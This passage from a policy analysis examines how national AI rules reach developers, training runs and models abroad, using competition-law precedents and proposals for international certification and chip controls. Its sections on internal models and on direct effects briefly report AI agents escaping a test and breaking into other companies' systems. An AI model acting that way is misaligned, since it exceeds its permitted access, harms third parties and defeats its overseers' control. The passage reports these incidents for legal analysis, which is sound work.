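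Getty's claim against Stability is the main example of the gap for training elsewhere. A British rule covering data centres in Britain would have missed Stability's training, as the copyright statute did. The United States could have reached it through Amazon, which operated the computers, or through the chips. A British rule covering British developers wherever they work would also have applied, because Stability is an English company. Effects-based arguments have had mixed results. The Delhi judge accepted one for training in America, while Canada's Federal Court struck out the authors' claim against Meta. The AI Act's copyright duty is triggered by entering the EU market, so it covers foreign training. Shemtov argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* that Britain should not extend its rules to training overseas.

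A company with no local presence mainly creates an enforcement problem. The GDPR's effects-based rule covered Clearview, but Greece could not register its fine for collection. A rule based on the developer's home country would not have helped Greece, because Clearview is American. Greece also had no leverage through computing, because it supplies no chips that Clearview needs. The United States does have leverage over foreign data centres through the supply of chips. A rule triggered by access to a country's market gives that country some power over sales. DeepSeek changed its service to return to South Korea's app stores, but Apple and Google refused to remove it from their German stores.

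California's SB 53 requires large developers to report risks from the internal use of models they never release. The American rule on rented chips applies whether or not the customer sells the model, because it depends on the number of chips. The AI Act's duties for models depend on the European market, although the Commission believes that they cover some internal uses. An effects-based rule has few effects to regulate while a model stays inside the company. The July breach, for example, became other countries' concern only after OpenAI's agents got out.

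A rule based only on a developer's headquarters would have stopped covering Manus when it moved to Singapore. China kept its power over the company through the founders and the origin of the technology. British Columbia kept its power over Clearview after the company withdrew, and New York's law would still cover a developer that left the state but kept its customers there. Compute-based rules also continue to apply after a move for as long as the developer needs the same chips or cloud services.

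The gap created by publishing model weights, as DeepSeek does, is the hardest to close, because neither a cloud provider nor a chip exporter can stop people from running copies on their own computers. A developer's home country could require tests before publication, but for DeepSeek that country is China. The European Commission treats publication as placing a model on the market, so the AI Act can cover the release but not later copies. A country that suffers harm later can prosecute the person who misused the weights, if it can find that person.

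The OpenAI research model that took part in the July breach had no customers, which makes it hard for the European Commission to rely on a market trigger. California could sue under its general laws because it is OpenAI's home state. A victim's country can base jurisdiction on the effects there, but usually only after the damage is done. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions another incident, a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office. A cloud provider that can stop a dangerous run could act sooner, but it would have to recognise the run and be within the jurisdiction of a government that wanted it stopped.

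### The four-country firm again

The example firm incorporates in A, trains in B, sells in C and uses data about people in D. If only its staff in A can use its strongest model, A can demand risk reports and B can ask the data centre for records. C's market trigger does not apply to that model, even if revenue from C's customers paid for it. D can apply an effects-based privacy law to the data, but it cannot regulate the model itself until the model affects people there.

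If the firm moves its headquarters to a fifth country, A loses its claim unless its law also covers companies with the same owners or with staff still in A. B and C keep theirs as long as the firm trains in B and sells in C.

Publishing the weights changes D's position the most. If D follows the European Commission's view of public repositories, the firm has placed a model on D's market, and D's market trigger applies for the first time. D can then order a withdrawal, but it will be less effective because people have already begun copying the weights.

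If the chips in B are American designs, the United States can also claim jurisdiction, but its rule on rented chips would restrict the firm only if the firm or its parent were headquartered in China or another listed country.

### The effects rule in competition law

Only an effects-based rule gives D a claim to jurisdiction when nobody there buys or uses the product. Such rules have been used longest in competition law, where American courts have applied them since the 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa.

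In 1928 Alcoa transferred its foreign properties to a new Canadian company called Limited and issued Limited's shares to its own shareholders. Limited then joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a Swiss company that set production quotas. Under a 1936 agreement, a member that exceeded its quota paid a royalty, which the Swiss company divided among the members.

In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Hand held that a state may penalise foreigners for conduct abroad "that has consequences within its borders". He required that the parties to an agreement had intended to affect American imports and had actually affected them. The trial judge had found no material effect because imports rose in 1936 and 1937. Hand disagreed, since imports can rise and still be lower than they would have been without the agreement.

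The Alcoa case is also the best precedent on relocation. Limited had nearly the same owners as Alcoa but was formally separate, and the two shared no officers after mid-1931. American law still applied to Limited because the test concerned effects on the American market. An AI developer that moved its riskiest work to a foreign sister company would face the same difficulty under an effects-based rule.

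Congress wrote a narrower version in 1982, under which American competition law applies to most foreign trade only if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce and that effect gives rise to the claim. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to companies that had fixed vitamin prices around the world. An American buyer could sue over higher prices in the United States, but a buyer in Ecuador could not sue in American courts over higher prices in Ecuador if the two harms were independent.

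The court relied on comity. Justice Breyer asked why American law should replace other countries' own decisions about how to protect their customers. He also rejected weighing foreign interests case by case as too complex to work. Governments including Canada's, Germany's and Japan's had filed briefs against the foreign buyers. According to *National Courts, Global Cartels*, they objected in particular to treble damages, which give a successful claimant three times its loss.

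The buyers who lost came from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) endorses legal scholar Ralf Michaels's criticism that these countries had no effective remedies, so the court's respect for foreign sovereignty left the buyers with nothing. Similarly, if American law covers only harm to Americans, a country without a capable AI regulator could gain little from the developer being in San Francisco.

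The blog also notes that the Supreme Court has since preferred the presumption against extraterritoriality to Breyer's approach. A U.S. legislature that wants an effects-based AI law should therefore state expressly how far the law applies abroad.

### Intel and the meaning of "substantial"

The EU's General Court accepted a similar test in 1999, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first did so in 2017, in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (Competition Bulletin, 2017). The European Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep computer makers from buying chips from its rival AMD. Part of the case concerned agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, for chips that Intel delivered in China.

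Intel argued that these agreements could not have a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect in Europe, because they involved few computers. The judges held that probable effects were enough to meet the foreseeability requirement. They also considered Intel's conduct as a whole, because the Lenovo agreements were part of a strategy to keep laptops with AMD chips off the market everywhere, including in Europe. Judging each agreement separately would have split the strategy into pieces that might each escape EU law.

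The law firm Linklaters (2017) reads this as a very low threshold. According to EUbusiness, the court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined the rebates, but the jurisdiction ruling stood. Intel had also warned of conflicts between competition authorities and of double punishment, but the judges did not address these concerns separately in their reasoning on jurisdiction.

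The reasoning behind the refusal to divide Intel's conduct could also let a regulator treat a training run as one project even if the developer had split it among several countries or subsidiaries.

### From higher prices to catastrophic risk

Competition authorities usually investigate conduct that has already happened. They can then fine the companies, and buyers can claim their losses. This approach does not suit the risks in SB 53, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, because a fine would not undo the harm and the damages might exceed everything the developer owns.

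Merger control is a closer comparison because it works in advance. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for approval, and whether a merger is large enough depends on their turnover, including their turnover in the EU, which they can calculate beforehand. The 1999 ruling that first accepted the effects test upheld the Commission's ban on a merger of platinum businesses in South Africa. The merger's effects justified the Commission's power over it under international law, but the companies could tell from their turnover that they had to notify it. An AI law could similarly require developers to notify training runs above a FLOP threshold, and justify that duty by the runs' possible effects on the country.

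Foreseeability is harder to apply to AI risk. Suppose a training run has one chance in a thousand of leading to an incident with $1 billion of damage. The expected damage of $1 million is substantial, but the incident is very unlikely. The Intel judges asked about probable effects, and a court could hold that this one is not probable. A legislature could avoid the problem by defining the relevant effect as the creation of a serious risk.

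A regulator would also have to show that the effect was direct or immediate. The vitamin makers raised prices and their customers paid them. But when a hacker uses a developer's model to attack a hospital, at least one criminal stands between the developer and the harm, and the attack often comes long after the model's release. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company by itself causes harm much more directly, so the Hugging Face breach fits the competition cases better than the misuse of published weights does.

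In competition law, the substantial-effect requirement limits how many countries can claim jurisdiction, since most products sell poorly in most places. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a risk to every country, so every country could claim jurisdiction over its training. Some legislatures have already chosen broad wording. Future Proof's *The Authority Stack* says that South Korea's AI Basic Act covers systems whose effects reach Korea.

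Intel's case is also a poor guide to enforcement against a company with no presence in Europe. The Commission inspected Intel's premises in Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2005. It could investigate the company and collect its fine in Europe, which no European regulator has managed with Clearview.

### What wide reach costs

If many countries apply their laws to the same developer, those laws can conflict. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen American technology companies that they could violate American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so it may struggle to obey a European order without changing the American product.

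Data centres have the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a cloud company's home country and the country that hosts its servers can impose contradictory duties. The new American chip rule can add further duties even when the United States is neither country. If the EU used its blocking statute against that rule, a Dutch operator could lose its supply of chips by serving a Chinese customer, or break EU law by refusing to do so on American orders.

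Governments also retaliate. China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act. That dispute was about online speech, but the objection to the AI Act is similar. A policy analyst at the Heartland Institute, an American conservative and libertarian group, complained that European authorities can now enforce rules "that reach American companies and technologies", according to Architecture & Governance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*.

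The United States has used its power over developers more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not separate American citizens from everyone else, so it blocked public access to the models worldwide. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after the company agreed to new cybersecurity safeguards and testing. Customers in Europe and Asia lost a service for 18 days because of a decision their governments had no part in. Such orders are quick and effective, but they give other countries a reason to build or buy models that Washington cannot cut off, which would weaken its power over developers later.

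Market triggers are less abrupt, but people in the regulated market may get products late. FII Institute (2026), an investment foundation, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. The firms gave their own reasons for the delays, and their answers concern European regulation broadly, so the survey is better evidence that the rules have these effects than of how large the effects are.

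Regulators must also choose whom to pursue under a broad law, since they could not investigate every company that a rule like British Columbia's might cover. The easiest targets are companies that have local offices or want to keep local customers, so OpenAI answers the Commission's questions while Clearview ignores its fines. Foreign companies may also suspect that regulators favour domestic ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries, counts rulings against foreign AI providers as evidence of enforcement capacity, so a country could meet that criterion without ever acting against its own developers.

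### Certifying countries

International agreement could reduce these conflicts by leaving each developer to its home regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work with national regulators on minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

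As one possible standard, they suggest three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and a company licence if they trained on a large scale. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not serve unlicensed developers. The FLOP threshold is now far too low to cover only frontier models, but they expect regulators to adjust it. The data-centre threshold is close to that of the American rule on rented chips, which begins to apply at roughly 760 H100s.

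Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short. Similarly, ports may detain or turn away ships from countries that do not meet shipping standards. Trager and his co-authors also cite a 2022 study that found that treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

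Certification would close several of the gaps in the table at once. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose chips and customers. A developer that trained there would have its products barred elsewhere. Internal models would need licences at home, and the home regulator could enforce its rules against a company with no presence abroad. Small countries that host data centres could ask the organisation to inspect firms for them, which would help those with few AI inspectors.

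Downloaded weights would still be a problem, because customs officers can stop a machine but may not notice a file crossing the border. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. The scheme would also do little for the people in Clearview's database unless its minimum standards covered privacy as well as dangerous capabilities.

To stop countries from leaving enforcement to others, the proposal could make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified developers would then lose its own certificate. This is a clever answer to a common weakness of treaties, but it depends on the largest markets taking part. According to the proposal, if one key state left, others could follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

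The United States, which has no federal law on frontier AI, is the most obvious candidate for that departure. If it failed to qualify, every certified country would have to give up American models and chips, and hardly any would. Aviation avoids this problem because the countries that airlines most want to fly to also have strong regulators. A board that gave the leading AI countries more influence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for countries advanced in nuclear technology, might persuade the United States to join. But it might also let those countries write rules that suit their own developers.

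China and the United States would each worry about inspectors learning their secrets, so the proposal leaves inspections of companies mainly to national regulators. A 2025 article, *AI regulation*, expects fragmentation with "occasional bursts of cooperation", which seems a more realistic forecast for the near future than a worldwide system. But the certification scheme could begin with a small group of countries, an option the proposal recommends considering.

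### Chips as the condition of membership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes relying mainly on hardware. Countries would regulate training runs on their territory and those by companies headquartered there, and an international agency would check their regulatory systems. Only countries with a certified system could import advanced chips, under an agreement Belfield calls a non-proliferation treaty for AI, after the one that limits nuclear weapons.

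Chips are easier to control than software, and few companies make them. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. He also describes how an auditor could look for hidden training runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported run.

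He acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make his plan much less attractive, because it assumes that the strongest models will keep needing enormous concentrations of chips. The plan also gives most of the power to the countries that control the chip supply, and the chip rule of November 2026 already uses that power to stop rivals from getting computing capacity. Countries would accept inspections under a safety agreement only if they believed it had a different purpose.

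*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a smaller arrangement for allies. A cloud company would report a large training run to the government of the country where the customer is based, and that government would share some of the information with the United States. An American company would then not have to report directly to Washington on a French customer, and France would have the authority to act on what it learned. This is less reliable when the developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the company would be reporting on itself, so the paper recommends additional outside scrutiny for such developers.

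### The American bills

The FRONTIER Act in the US House would affect all of these schemes, because most leading developers are in the United States. To close the gaps in the state laws, it would have to treat affiliates as one developer, which SB 53 does not do. It could cover foreign developers with American customers through a market trigger like New York's.

Foreign developers that neither sell nor operate in the United States would remain outside such a law. Chip controls are the only American measure likely to affect them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give those controls a firmer statutory basis. If Congress enacted both that bill and the FRONTIER Act, and the FRONTIER Act imposed serious duties of its own, the United States would have rules for domestic developers and a means of restricting foreign ones. BIS could also make the developer's safety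 practices a condition of chip licences, but licensing now depends mainly on where the customer's parent company is based.

A law's duties matter as much as its reach. Before the June order to Anthropic, federal oversight relied largely on a voluntary testing scheme, which excluded licensing and was expected to exempt open-weight models. A federal law with duties that light would be a poor replacement for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

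Developer-based rules are the best starting point for frontier models, because the developer's home country can act before a release and punish a company that disobeys. Compute-based rules are better for finding training runs that a developer has not reported, and for restricting developers whose home country will not regulate them. Effects-based rules suit privacy and compensation, where the harm falls on identifiable people and a court can order payment, provided the company has assets to seize. A country with neither developers nor chips has to rely mainly on its market, and it can bargain better in a group, as EU members do, than alone.
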